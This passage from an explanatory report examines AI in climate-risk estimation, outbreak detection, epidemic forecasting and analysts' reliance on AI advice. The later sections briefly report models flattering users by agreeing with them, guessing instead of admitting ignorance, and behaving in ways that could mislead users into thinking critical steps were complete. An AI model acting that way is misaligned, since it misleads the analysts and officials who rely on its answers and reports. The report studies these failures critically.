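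Suppose the ministry finds 200,000 papers that might be relevant. Its researchers label 2,000 of them, and two people label some of the same papers to see whether they agree. The model then selects 20,000 papers, and a check of a random sample suggests that 80% of them (16,000) are relevant. The researchers also read a random 500 of the 180,000 papers that the model rejected and find two relevant ones. That rate, 0.4%, suggests the model missed about 720 relevant papers. Because the researchers found only two, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 90 to 2,600, so the map could contain between 86% and 99% of the relevant studies.

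This check measures how well the model sorted the papers, not whether the studies are right. The map can also mislead people, because places with few researchers and weather stations will look empty even if heat kills many people there. The ministry should mark these places as unknown rather than safe, and ask local doctors what they have seen.

### Simulating decades of weather

Researchers estimate how often dangerous weather will occur later in the century by running climate models under assumed levels of greenhouse gas emissions. These runs are slow and may contain few rare events, or none. If a severe heat wave has a 1% chance each year, a 100-year simulation has about a 37% chance of containing none.

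An emulator is a fast learned model that imitates a slower one. Developers can train it on past weather, on the output of a physics-based climate model, or on both. If it can simulate 10,000 years, it should produce about 100 once-in-a-century heat waves, give or take ten. The longer simulation reduces the error from having too few simulated years, but not other errors. If the original climate model makes heat waves too rare, the emulator will probably do the same, and simulating 10,000 years will make the wrong estimate look precise.

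Sun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to climate emulators as well as weather models, so the storms missing from their experiment are a particular concern here. An emulator that cannot produce storms stronger than those in its training data would leave such storms out of its estimate of future risk, and the ministry might not build its hospital to withstand them.

One possible solution is to combine an emulator with a physics model, as *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) does. In rare-event sampling, researchers stop simulations heading toward ordinary weather, make slightly altered copies of those heading toward an extreme, and correct the probabilities for this selection. If the emulator only helps choose which simulations to copy, the physics model still produces the extreme weather.

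Learned models can also produce a single storm to plan for. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to calculate how small changes to the starting conditions would alter the outcome, then adjusted those conditions until the storm turned toward the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. The ministry could use such a storm to test its evacuation plans. The method gives a scenario and its consequences but not its probability, and scientists still have to judge whether the storm is realistic.

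### Damage and tipping points

Estimating the damage from weather takes more judgment. Researchers often use a damage function, a formula for how losses grow with warming. Suppose they estimate from past data that 1°C of warming costs an economy 0.25% of its income. If losses grow with the square of warming, 4°C will cost 4%. If they grow with the cube, it will cost 16%. Both formulas fit the past data at 1°C, so researchers cannot tell from those data which is right. People have to judge whether hospitals, farms and power grids will adapt or start to fail together.

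A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse, such as the loss of a large ice sheet or the collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. Nobody has measured such a collapse with modern instruments, so estimates combine climate models, evidence from the distant past and expert judgment.

These expert judgments can affect the risk estimate more than anything the emulator calculates. Suppose the ministry expects ordinary climate damage of $1 billion and thinks crossing a tipping point would add $50 billion. If experts put the chance of crossing it at 1%, the tipping point adds $0.5 billion to the expected loss. If they put the chance at 10%, it adds $5 billion, five times the ordinary damage. Simulating more heat waves would not show which probability is right.

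The ministry should therefore show the results for several damage functions and tipping-point probabilities, along with who chose each one and why. An AI system can find studies the experts missed or challenge their assumptions, but it would have no better track record than they do at estimating these probabilities. Even accurate forecasts of related quantities that can be checked soon, such as next year's ocean temperatures, would be only weak evidence that a forecast of a collapse decades away is right.

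### Why forecasters trust a model

Forecasters see results often enough to base their trust in a model on its performance. Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 as a time of learning about the new AI models and building trust in them. The center tested the models before using them for operational decisions and watched how they did in different situations. They were useful for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, because they identified its likely track and strength early. Hogsett warns against judging a model by one storm and notes that physics models did better on other storms.

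The center's forecasters also knew the DeepMind model well. Google's engineers worked closely with scientists at the center and at Colorado State University to develop it, according to Michigan Public (2025). In *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues review research on trust in AI for weather and other environmental sciences, and suggest that developers may underestimate the importance of involving users. Wood also recommends involving them.

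The hurricane center's experience fits this advice but doesn't prove it, because the model was also very accurate and forecasters might have trusted it just as much if Google had delivered it finished. To test the advice, researchers would need to give the same model to similar groups of forecasters, involve only some of the groups in developing it, and measure whether those groups were better at telling when it was wrong. If involvement only made forecasters trust the model more, it could worsen over-reliance.

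Bostrom and colleagues also describe a theory that people who know a technology judge it by its past performance, while people who don't judge it by whether they share values with those responsible for it. If so, the center's forecasters may trust DeepMind because they have seen its errors, and the ministry may trust the forecast because it trusts the center. Researchers struggle to separate these two kinds of trust in practice, and Bostrom and colleagues call for better ways to measure how trust changes with experience and circumstances.

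Forecasters may need to trust a model for one task and not for another. The European weather center's learned model forecast hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but was worse than a simple baseline on intensity. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to about a third of its previous level in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the single forecast, not to the ensembles that hurricane forecasters prefer. Lowry therefore advised forecasters to stay wary when the ensembles predict low intensity.

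## Pandemics: detecting outbreaks and forecasting their course

Hurricane forecasters can follow a storm by satellite from the day it forms. Epidemiologists first have to discover that an outbreak exists, sometimes from a few puzzling cases on another continent. They then have to forecast its course, which people may change by reacting to the forecast.

### From a news story to an alert

Official counts of cases and hospital admissions are fairly reliable, but they arrive late and omit diseases that doctors have not yet recognized. News stories, social media posts and messages between doctors arrive sooner but are more often wrong. Health agencies use software to collect and sort these reports.

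The World Health Organization (WHO) leads one such system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS). Togami, Griffith and colleagues (2022) report in *The World Health Organization's public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* that EIOS gathered material in many languages from more than 13,000 sources. Users filter the articles by topic, place, language and source. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organizations were using the system, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*.

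Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023), in *Global public health intelligence*, divide WHO's work into four steps and illustrate them with a cholera outbreak in an unnamed country:

1. **Detection.** An analyst using EIOS finds an article about unexpected deaths among people with fever, vomiting and diarrhea. The analyst looks for other reports, checks how common cholera is in that province, and asks WHO's cholera specialists whether the case is worth pursuing.
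2. **Verification.** WHO's office in the country asks the health ministry, which confirms the report the next day. WHO has staff in 147 countries and territories who can do this.
3. **Risk assessment.** Analysts judge how much harm the outbreak could do, whether it is unusual, and whether it could cross borders or lead to travel and trade restrictions. A detailed assessment takes two or three days.
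4. **Reporting.** WHO informs governments through a closed website and, if the outbreak keeps growing, tells the public.

The software is used mostly in the first step, as a filter. People do nearly all the later work, which can be slow. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* attributes many late responses to the time it takes to verify reports.

WHO gave an algorithm a larger role from May 2021 to June 2022. Each week the algorithm used recent COVID-19 cases and deaths to set an initial alert level for every country. Staff then decided whether to change the level after considering factors such as crowded hospitals, new variants and unreliable data. Togami and colleagues do not report whether these changes made the levels more accurate. Staff also saw the algorithm's level before choosing their own, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

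### Lead times and false alarms

Agencies rarely measure how well these systems work, but Germany's public health institute did so in July 2023. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues, 2026) compared the 56 EIOS sources that the institute's analysts normally read with a broader set. Over two weeks, the institute reported 20 relevant signals of health threats abroad.

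| | 56 chosen sources | More than 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to read | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Relevant signals captured | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | About 2,200 |

The broader set typically captured a signal half a day earlier and caught one more signal, but it required about 31 times as much reading. Four of the 20 signals came only from restricted official sources, so no scan of the public internet could have found them. The true catch rate was probably lower than 75% or 80%, because the 20 signals were the ones the institute itself had reported, which excludes any threat that everyone missed.

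The evaluation also found that 21 of the 56 chosen sources had stopped supplying articles by December 2023, a fault that nobody had been monitoring. A broken source looks the same to an analyst as one with nothing to report, so an agency should set an automatic warning for sources that stop supplying articles.

The effect of the signals is less clear. The institute reported 223 between February and August 2023, and 27 of them reached the weekly conference where German health authorities discuss current threats. Only two of the six analysts agreed that signals from EIOS led to public health action. EIOS (2025) has since released a version with more AI and new data sources, so the institute would need to repeat its test.

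Sewage can also give early warning, because infected people shed virus whether or not they see a doctor. In 2020, the engineer Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the coronavirus in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut. The sewage signal was six to eight days ahead of positive tests when these were counted by the date officials reported them, but at most two days ahead when counted by the date people took them. Most of the six-to-eight-day lead was therefore due to slow reporting. The signal was also one to four days ahead of hospital admissions, which could help a hospital arrange extra staff. But laboratories usually test for particular viruses, so routine sewage testing may miss a new one.

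### The early COVID-19 alerts

People often cite COVID-19 as proof that AI can detect a pandemic before humans do. The timeline below combines accounts from AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*, Fortune (2020), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*, and remarks to Canada's parliament recorded on openparliament.ca.

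| Who | When | What they sent | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthMap, an automated system in Boston | December 30, 2019, 11:12 p.m. in Boston | A brief alert, ranked 3 out of 5 for seriousness | Its researchers took days to recognize its importance |
| ProMED, a network of experts | About half an hour later | A more detailed report by human editors | EIOS picked it up and alerted WHO headquarters |
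| Taiwan's disease control agency | December 31 | An email asking WHO for more information | Taiwan began health checks on flights from Wuhan |
| GPHIN, Canada's monitoring network | December 31 | An entry in its daily report to senior managers | The managers began to organize a response |
| BlueDot, a Canadian company | December 31 | An alert about unusual pneumonia | Its founder helped study which cities had the most flights from Wuhan |

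HealthMap's lead over people was small. ProMED's deputy editor, Marjorie Pollack, had started working on a report four hours before HealthMap's alert, after a contact sent her a social media post about a notice from Wuhan's health agency.

*Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) gives a different order. It dates ProMED's report to December 30, one day before China's official announcement, and HealthMap's to December 31. Time zones probably explain the difference. When HealthMap sent its alert, it was 12:12 p.m. on December 31 in Wuhan. The city published its official bulletin that afternoon, so both systems were probably ahead of it by hours rather than a day.

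WHO learned of the outbreak by three separate routes on December 31, the day of BlueDot's alert. *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI* repeats a stronger claim, that BlueDot was about a week ahead, but that lead is over the official acknowledgment that a new coronavirus had emerged, which came well after the first warnings. The systems could not have warned much earlier, because they depended on what people had put online. Doctors in Wuhan had already noticed the unusual cases and sent samples to laboratories.

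Automated searches can find a disease that has no name yet. Valentin and colleagues studied 275 relevant articles found by PADI-web, a French system that monitors animal diseases. Searches for symptoms found 55% of them, and searches for known diseases found the rest, often because journalists compared the new illness with bird flu or swine fever. The researchers suggest adding words such as "mysterious" and "unknown" to the searches.

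Judging HealthMap's alert fairly also requires knowing how many other alerts it ranked 3 out of 5 that month and how many of those were not followed by an outbreak. Being first to report a pandemic does not by itself show that a system is useful, because one that warns about every cluster of pneumonia will eventually be first.

How people responded to the warnings mattered far more than the half hour between them. WHO alerted all governments on January 5 and declared an international emergency on January 30, when 18 countries outside China had 98 known cases. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) found that a minority of governments, mostly those with experience of related diseases such as SARS, acted on the early reports. Thailand had activated its emergency center by January 4, before its first case. Most countries waited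 until March, and the panel called February a lost month. The panel recommended more machine learning for detection, but also much faster verification and response.

### How forecast hubs work

Once an outbreak is spreading, hospitals need to know how many patients to expect. Many research groups produce forecasts, and a forecast hub collects them in a common format so anyone can compare them. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* describes the US hub, which opened in April 2020. More than 90 teams contributed, and by May 2022 the hub held forecasts from 110 models. Each week the hub combined the latest forecasts into a single one, called an ensemble, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published.

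Teams submit ranges as well as single numbers. Suppose a team gives an 80% chance that a region will have between 100 and 200 admissions next week. The score for this range is

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

where α is the probability the team gave to outcomes outside the range, here 0.2. If there are 150 admissions, the team scores 100. If there are 230, it scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. A more cautious team that gave a range of 80 to 250 would score 170 in both cases. Lower is better, so narrow ranges pay off only if they are right often enough.

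The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores for several such ranges with the error of the middle estimate. If a forecast is a single number, the WIS is the size of its error.

### Where the pooled forecast succeeded and failed

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of US deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from multiple models, was the most consistently accurate. About a third of the 27 individual models failed to beat a simple baseline. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for forecasts one week ahead.

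*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) reported worse results for individual models. Most of the 22 it tested on deaths in 2021 did worse than a naive baseline, and many gave narrow ranges that turned out to be wrong. It covered a different period and used a different scoring method, but also found that the CDC's ensemble did well.

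*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* followed 13 teams for ten weeks in late 2020, as both countries tightened restrictions. The ensemble, which pooled the teams' forecasts, did well, especially at giving ranges that contained the outcome, but it was not clearly better than the best single models.

Case forecasts were less reliable than death forecasts. Lopez and colleagues (2024) evaluated US case forecasts one to four weeks ahead and found that the ensembles again did better than other approaches. But as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within ranges that should have contained 95% of them. Hospitals most need warnings at those times. A good average score could hide this failure, since cases change slowly in most weeks.

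### People against models

Human judgment did surprisingly well at forecasting COVID-19 cases. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compared the combined weekly forecasts of researchers and volunteers with the ensemble of the hub's other models. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's weighted interval score (WIS), for which lower is better, was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths. The crowd was overconfident, but it did better than the ensemble on cases at every range from one to four weeks.

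One likely reason is that deaths follow cases by a few weeks. A model can estimate the delay and the share of patients who die, then forecast deaths largely from cases that have already happened. Future cases depend more on what people and governments do next, and human forecasters can read about plans that are not yet in the data.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reports a follow-up study from May to August 2021. The crowd predicted both cases and deaths about as well as the European hub's ensemble, though the result depended on details of the scoring. The researchers also had people forecast how many others each infected person would infect, then used a model to convert that number into cases and deaths. This method did about as well as direct human forecasts on cases and worse on deaths.

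These studies predate today's language models. AI systems now forecast short-term public questions about as well as very good human forecasters, so they could probably supply some of the same judgment at much lower cost. A hub could test this by collecting forecasts from AI systems and a human crowd in the same weeks.

### AI-written code and simulated behavior

AI can also write the forecasting models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a Google system in which a language model writes a program, tests it on past data, and keeps revising the versions that score well. The researchers used it to forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19 in the 2024–25 season. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS, where lower is better) of 26, compared with 29 for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble, and were more accurate than the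 ensemble's in most of the 52 states and territories.

This 10% improvement is impressive because the ensemble was the standard to beat. But the test was retrospective, while the hub's teams had to forecast live, using admission counts that hospitals might later correct and without the chance to try another method after seeing how the season went. The Google researchers limited the benefit of hindsight by using earlier weeks to choose each program and later weeks to score it. Newer language models would probably write better programs, and entering those programs in a live hub would show whether the advantage holds.

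Other systems use language models to represent factors that are hard to put into an equation. *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (2025) uses two agents to add context to forecasts of hand, foot and mouth disease. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) introduces GABLE, which uses a language model to predict how people will change their contact with one another during an epidemic. An ordinary epidemic model then calculates the resulting infections.

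GABLE's average WIS was 1,298, compared with 2,443 for the same epidemic model when it assumed that contacts would not change, and between 3,047 and 4,148 for three standard statistical methods. One week ahead, GABLE was no better than the best statistical method (782 compared with 781). Its advantage appeared at two to four weeks, which makes sense because changes in behavior take time to affect infections.

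The researchers gave GABLE only information from before each forecast, but they ran the test on past data, which the language model may have seen in training. The reported scores also compare GABLE with simpler methods rather than a hub's ensemble. When governments changed policies after a forecast, GABLE's predictions of contact differed from those it made once it knew the new policies.

### Google Flu Trends

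An earlier Google system also did well on past data, then failed in use. Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many people had flu. Its developers compared 50 million common searches with CDC records and kept the 45 that best matched the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. On data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. They were also available one to two weeks sooner.

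In the winter of 2012–13, Google's flu estimate at one point reached about double the CDC's figure. In a 2014 article in *Science*, the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues showed that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. Google closed the website in 2015.

The system depended on a stable relationship between being sick and searching. Suppose that in a normal week, 10,000 people with flu and 2,000 healthy people search for flu symptoms. If alarming news leads another 12,000 healthy people to search, the total doubles even though no more people are sick. Heavy news coverage probably had this effect in 2012–13. Lazer and colleagues also suspected changes to Google's search engine, which had begun suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses. Outsiders could not separate the two causes because Google never published the full list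 of search terms.

Routinely comparing Google's earlier estimates with the official figures, which arrived every week, would have revealed the problem much sooner. If an unbiased system is equally likely to be too high or too low, it should produce ten high estimates in a row by chance only about once in 1,000 tries. Such runs are somewhat more common in practice because errors in neighboring weeks tend to be similar, but chance can't plausibly explain estimates that were too high in 100 of 108 weeks.

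Google could also have compared its system with a simple projection of current flu levels from the CDC's older figures. Lazer and colleagues did this and found that the projection had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so here too adding the less accurate forecast improved the more accurate one.

Any system that uses online behavior needs such checks. John Brownstein, who helped create HealthMap, told Fortune that developers always have to retune their algorithms because people's online behavior keeps changing.

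### Forecasts that change the outcome

People's response to a forecast can change the course of an epidemic, but not the track of a hurricane. If the health ministry forecasts 8,000 hospital admissions next month, it may close schools, and worried people may stay at home. If only 3,000 people are then admitted, the forecast will score badly, even though it may have accurately estimated what would have happened otherwise and may have prevented 5,000 admissions.

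Sometimes no single forecast can be right. Suppose that officials will close schools if the forecast is above 5,000 hospital admissions, and that there will be 3,000 admissions if they do and 8,000 if they don't. Any forecast above 5,000 leads to 3,000 admissions, and any other forecast leads to 8,000.

An accurate forecast is possible if people respond to it gradually. If every 1,000 admissions in the forecast lead people to prevent 500, a forecast of F results in 8,000 − 0.5F admissions. The forecast comes true when F = 8,000 − 0.5F, which gives about 5,333. But the ministry should not choose that number just because it will score well. A higher forecast would prevent more admissions, although the ministry would lose the public's trust if it exaggerated on purpose.

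The German and Polish study reduced this problem by focusing on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, since new restrictions take time to affect reported cases. For longer periods, the ministry can ask for separate forecasts with schools open and closed, but it can score only the forecast whose condition is met. It should therefore write down the assumed measures before publishing a forecast, and record afterward which measures officials took and when.

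To measure how much a forecast changes behavior, the ministry could run a trial during an ordinary flu season. It could send weekly forecasts to a random half of its regions, leave the other half with the information they already use, and compare hospital admissions and the precautions people took between the two groups. The trial would show whether the forecasts helped, which an accuracy score alone doesn't measure.

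## Getting analysts to rely on the machine to the right degree

Even an accurate AI helps the health ministry only if its analysts follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Militaries have killed people both by following a system that was wrong and by overruling one that was right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which a Patriot missile system's automatic identification failed and three people died, partly because standard practice was to use the automated settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

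### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right:

| | Analyst follows the AI | Analyst rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

To count these outcomes, the ministry needs a log of each analyst's first answer, the AI's answer, the analyst's final answer and what turned out to be true. Only cases where the analyst and the AI first disagreed are informative, because an analyst who already agreed had nothing to follow. For yes-or-no questions, the rates are:

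over-reliance rate = switches to the AI's answer / cases where the analyst was right at first and the AI was wrong

under-reliance rate = refusals to switch / cases where the analyst was wrong at first and the AI was right

Suppose two teams each judge whether the faults in 1,000 incident reports will spread to other hospitals. With invented numbers, their logs might look like this:

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Hurried team ends up right | Skeptical team ends up right |
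|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Right | Wrong | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong | Right | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **840** | **840** |

Both teams are right 84% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't show that they have opposite problems. The hurried team has an over-reliance rate of 90% and an under-reliance rate of 10%. The skeptical team's rates are 10% and 50%. Telling analysts to trust the AI less would help the hurried team and hurt the skeptical one. Both teams do slightly worse than the AI alone, which is right 85% of the time. A team that always chose correctly between the analyst's answer and the AI's would be right 95% of the time.

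For probabilities, the ministry can use the log to measure how far an analyst moved toward the AI's estimate. An analyst who first says 10%, sees the AI's 30% and settles on 15% has moved a quarter of the way, giving the AI a weight of 0.25. The ministry can compare the average weight its analysts use with the best weight calculated from past outcomes.

People sometimes change an answer just because they get a second look, so the ministry should also ask analysts to reconsider some cases without seeing the AI's answer. The log also misses errors of omission, in which an analyst does nothing because the AI raised no alarm. To find those, the ministry needs to check a random sample of cases that the AI did not flag. A questionnaire cannot replace the log because it measures trust rather than reliance, as Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) explain in *To Trust or Distrust AI*.

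### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn studied it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden plane in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

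People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who got all five practice rounds wrong also switched more often than those who got all five right, at more than 25% of the time compared with 18%. But these figures count every switch, whether or not the advice was right, so they don't measure how often people over-relied on it.

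Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. These rates appear to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong one. If both groups were as accurate as they had been during practice, over-reliance as defined above would be about 11% for the cadets and 35% for the public.

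Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets had also been right in 77% of their practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A high over-reliance rate can therefore include many reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

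Skilled professionals over-rely on AI too. Tech Trenches' *If AI Writes It and Nobody Reads It, What's Your Job?* summarizes an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom worked on a problem chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's ability. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those who used it. Current models could probably solve that problem, but they have limits too, and a wrong answer may sound as confident as a right one.

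A more accurate AI can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites a study in which workers relied more on AI for harder tasks, even though its advice on those tasks was less accurate.

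### Rejecting good advice after an error

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favor of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is better. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) cites research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showing that people may abandon an algorithm after minor mistakes. In their 2015 experiments, people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make errors were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

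How much one error should lower an analyst's trust in a system depends on the system's earlier record. Suppose a system is equally likely to be a good one that is right 90% of the time or a poor one that is right 60% of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is poor. If it makes its first error after 20 correct answers, the odds are still more than 800 to 1 that it is good. This calculation assumes that all cases are alike, so an error on a new kind of fault may still be a good reason to stop using the system for that kind of fault.

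Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets and the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that rejecting good advice was far more common than following bad advice. This is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the figure would mean that about nine in ten people who received correct advice rejected it. The count apparently includes people who were already right and had no reason to change their answers.

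### Copying, checking and reasoning

Average rates can also hide large differences between people. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reported a pilot study in July with 78 people in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could use one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions about economics, business and international relations from the betting site Polymarket, and each person then entered a forecast. Afterward, Ming sorted the people who had used AI into three groups according to how they had worked. Lower Brier scores are better:

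| Who made the forecasts | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who copied the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, on average | 4 | 0.055 |
| Betting market | | 0.035 |

Those who used the model to check a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Ming thinks they used the model to reinforce their reasoning rather than challenge it. Flattery from the model could make this worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that some models agree with users more often than other people do, and that users trust those models more.

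The study cannot show that reasoning with a model causes better forecasts, because nobody assigned people to a style. Those who reasoned with the model scored much higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives. Among the people without AI, those who scored higher on these traits made more accurate forecasts, so the people who reasoned with the model might have done well using any method. There were also only nine of them, and teammates' results are not independent, since they discussed the same questions. Ming also excluded one person for having a negative Brier score, which is impossible for an average of squares and suggests an error in the data.

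The best group's average score was slightly worse than the market's, although Ming writes that the group matched or beat the market. The group scored better than the strongest models, which scored 0.046. Ming plans a larger study that will assign people to styles where possible.

### How often the machine guesses

Over-reliance would be less of a problem if AI systems admitted when they did not know something. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often each one guesses when it cannot answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) report very different rates:

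| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of an analyst's 100 questions. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 40, it will give about 24 wrong answers, so 28% of the answers the analyst sees will be wrong. If the second guesses on only 4%, it will give one or two wrong answers, which is less than 3% of the answers it gives. The guessing rate does not measure overall accuracy, though, because a model that knows more could guess at a higher rate and still make fewer mistakes.

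Agents can also make errors that are hard to notice. Business Today's *As companies lean on AI, a Microsoft study flags a growing risk* (2026) describes a test in which 19 models repeatedly edited work documents. After 20 rounds, three of the leading models at the time had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, often through a few severe errors that were easy to miss. Fortune (2026) quotes one AI company's warning that its model's behavior could mislead users into believing that critical steps were complete.

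### What changes how people rely on AI

Explanations are the most obvious remedy, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that studies of their effect on reliance conflict. They probably help most when they make errors easy to see, as when the university's security agent showed its evidence in the form analysts already used. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) write in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that long explanations can overload people, who then accept the answer by default. Mitchell and colleagues add that people mistake fluent writing and citations for signs of accuracy. Explaining why the model is uncertain may be more useful than arguing for its answer, because it can draw attention to inconsistencies.

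An AI's stated confidence helps only if it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A general warning does not do this, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed. If an AI were right on 95% of the cases it marked "confident" and 65% of those it marked "unsure," analysts could spend most of their time on the unsure cases.

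People also have to act on the information. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study in which information about a system gave people a more accurate idea of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. The West Point cadets, however, switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told testing was still under way. The comparison group from the public made almost no distinction. Responding to this information did not make the cadets more accurate in the experiment, because both kinds of adviser were right equally often, but it would help in real work if the descriptions were true.

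Requiring a first answer prevents the AI's answer from becoming the analyst's starting point. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites evidence that techniques like this, which force people to think before they accept advice, can reduce over-reliance. They don't eliminate it, since over-reliance persisted in the airplane experiments even though everyone had to answer first. Ahmed and colleagues warn that such techniques also add work and frustration. The ministry should still require a first answer on at least a sample of cases, because it needs those answers to calculate either reliance rate.

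The case for training with planted errors is partly indirect. If people become careless with automation that is always right, occasional errors should keep them alert. But the research on aversion suggests that those errors could also make analysts reject a good system. The ministry should therefore tell analysts that some errors are deliberate, reveal each one soon after the analyst answers, and leave them out of the AI's accuracy record. Other kinds of training can do harm. In the experiment with consultants, accuracy was 70.6% among those given only GPT-4 and 60.0% among those who also received guidance on writing instructions for it, perhaps because the guidance made them more confident in the results.

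Using AI only as a second opinion keeps the analyst in charge, but people in Ming's study who used a model this way had the worst scores. They chose to work this way, so the method itself may not have caused the low scores. A model that sees the analyst's guess may just agree with it. It is safer to have the AI answer without seeing the guess, as the ministry already does when it combines forecasts.

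Ming also tested a model that asked questions and refused to give answers on a separate group of 30 people. Thirty percent of them reasoned with the model, compared with 21% in the main study, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. People who would otherwise have copied the answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction with the model at about 1 or 2 out of 10.

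Under-reliance needs different remedies. *Generative AI in Action* cites evidence that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output, although their adjustments may make it less accurate. The ministry should choose a remedy for whichever is more common, over-reliance or under-reliance, try it with a random half of its analysts, and check the rates of both afterward. A warning that cuts over-reliance from 40% to 20% may not be worth using if it raises under-reliance from 20% to 60%.

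### Habitual approval and lost skills

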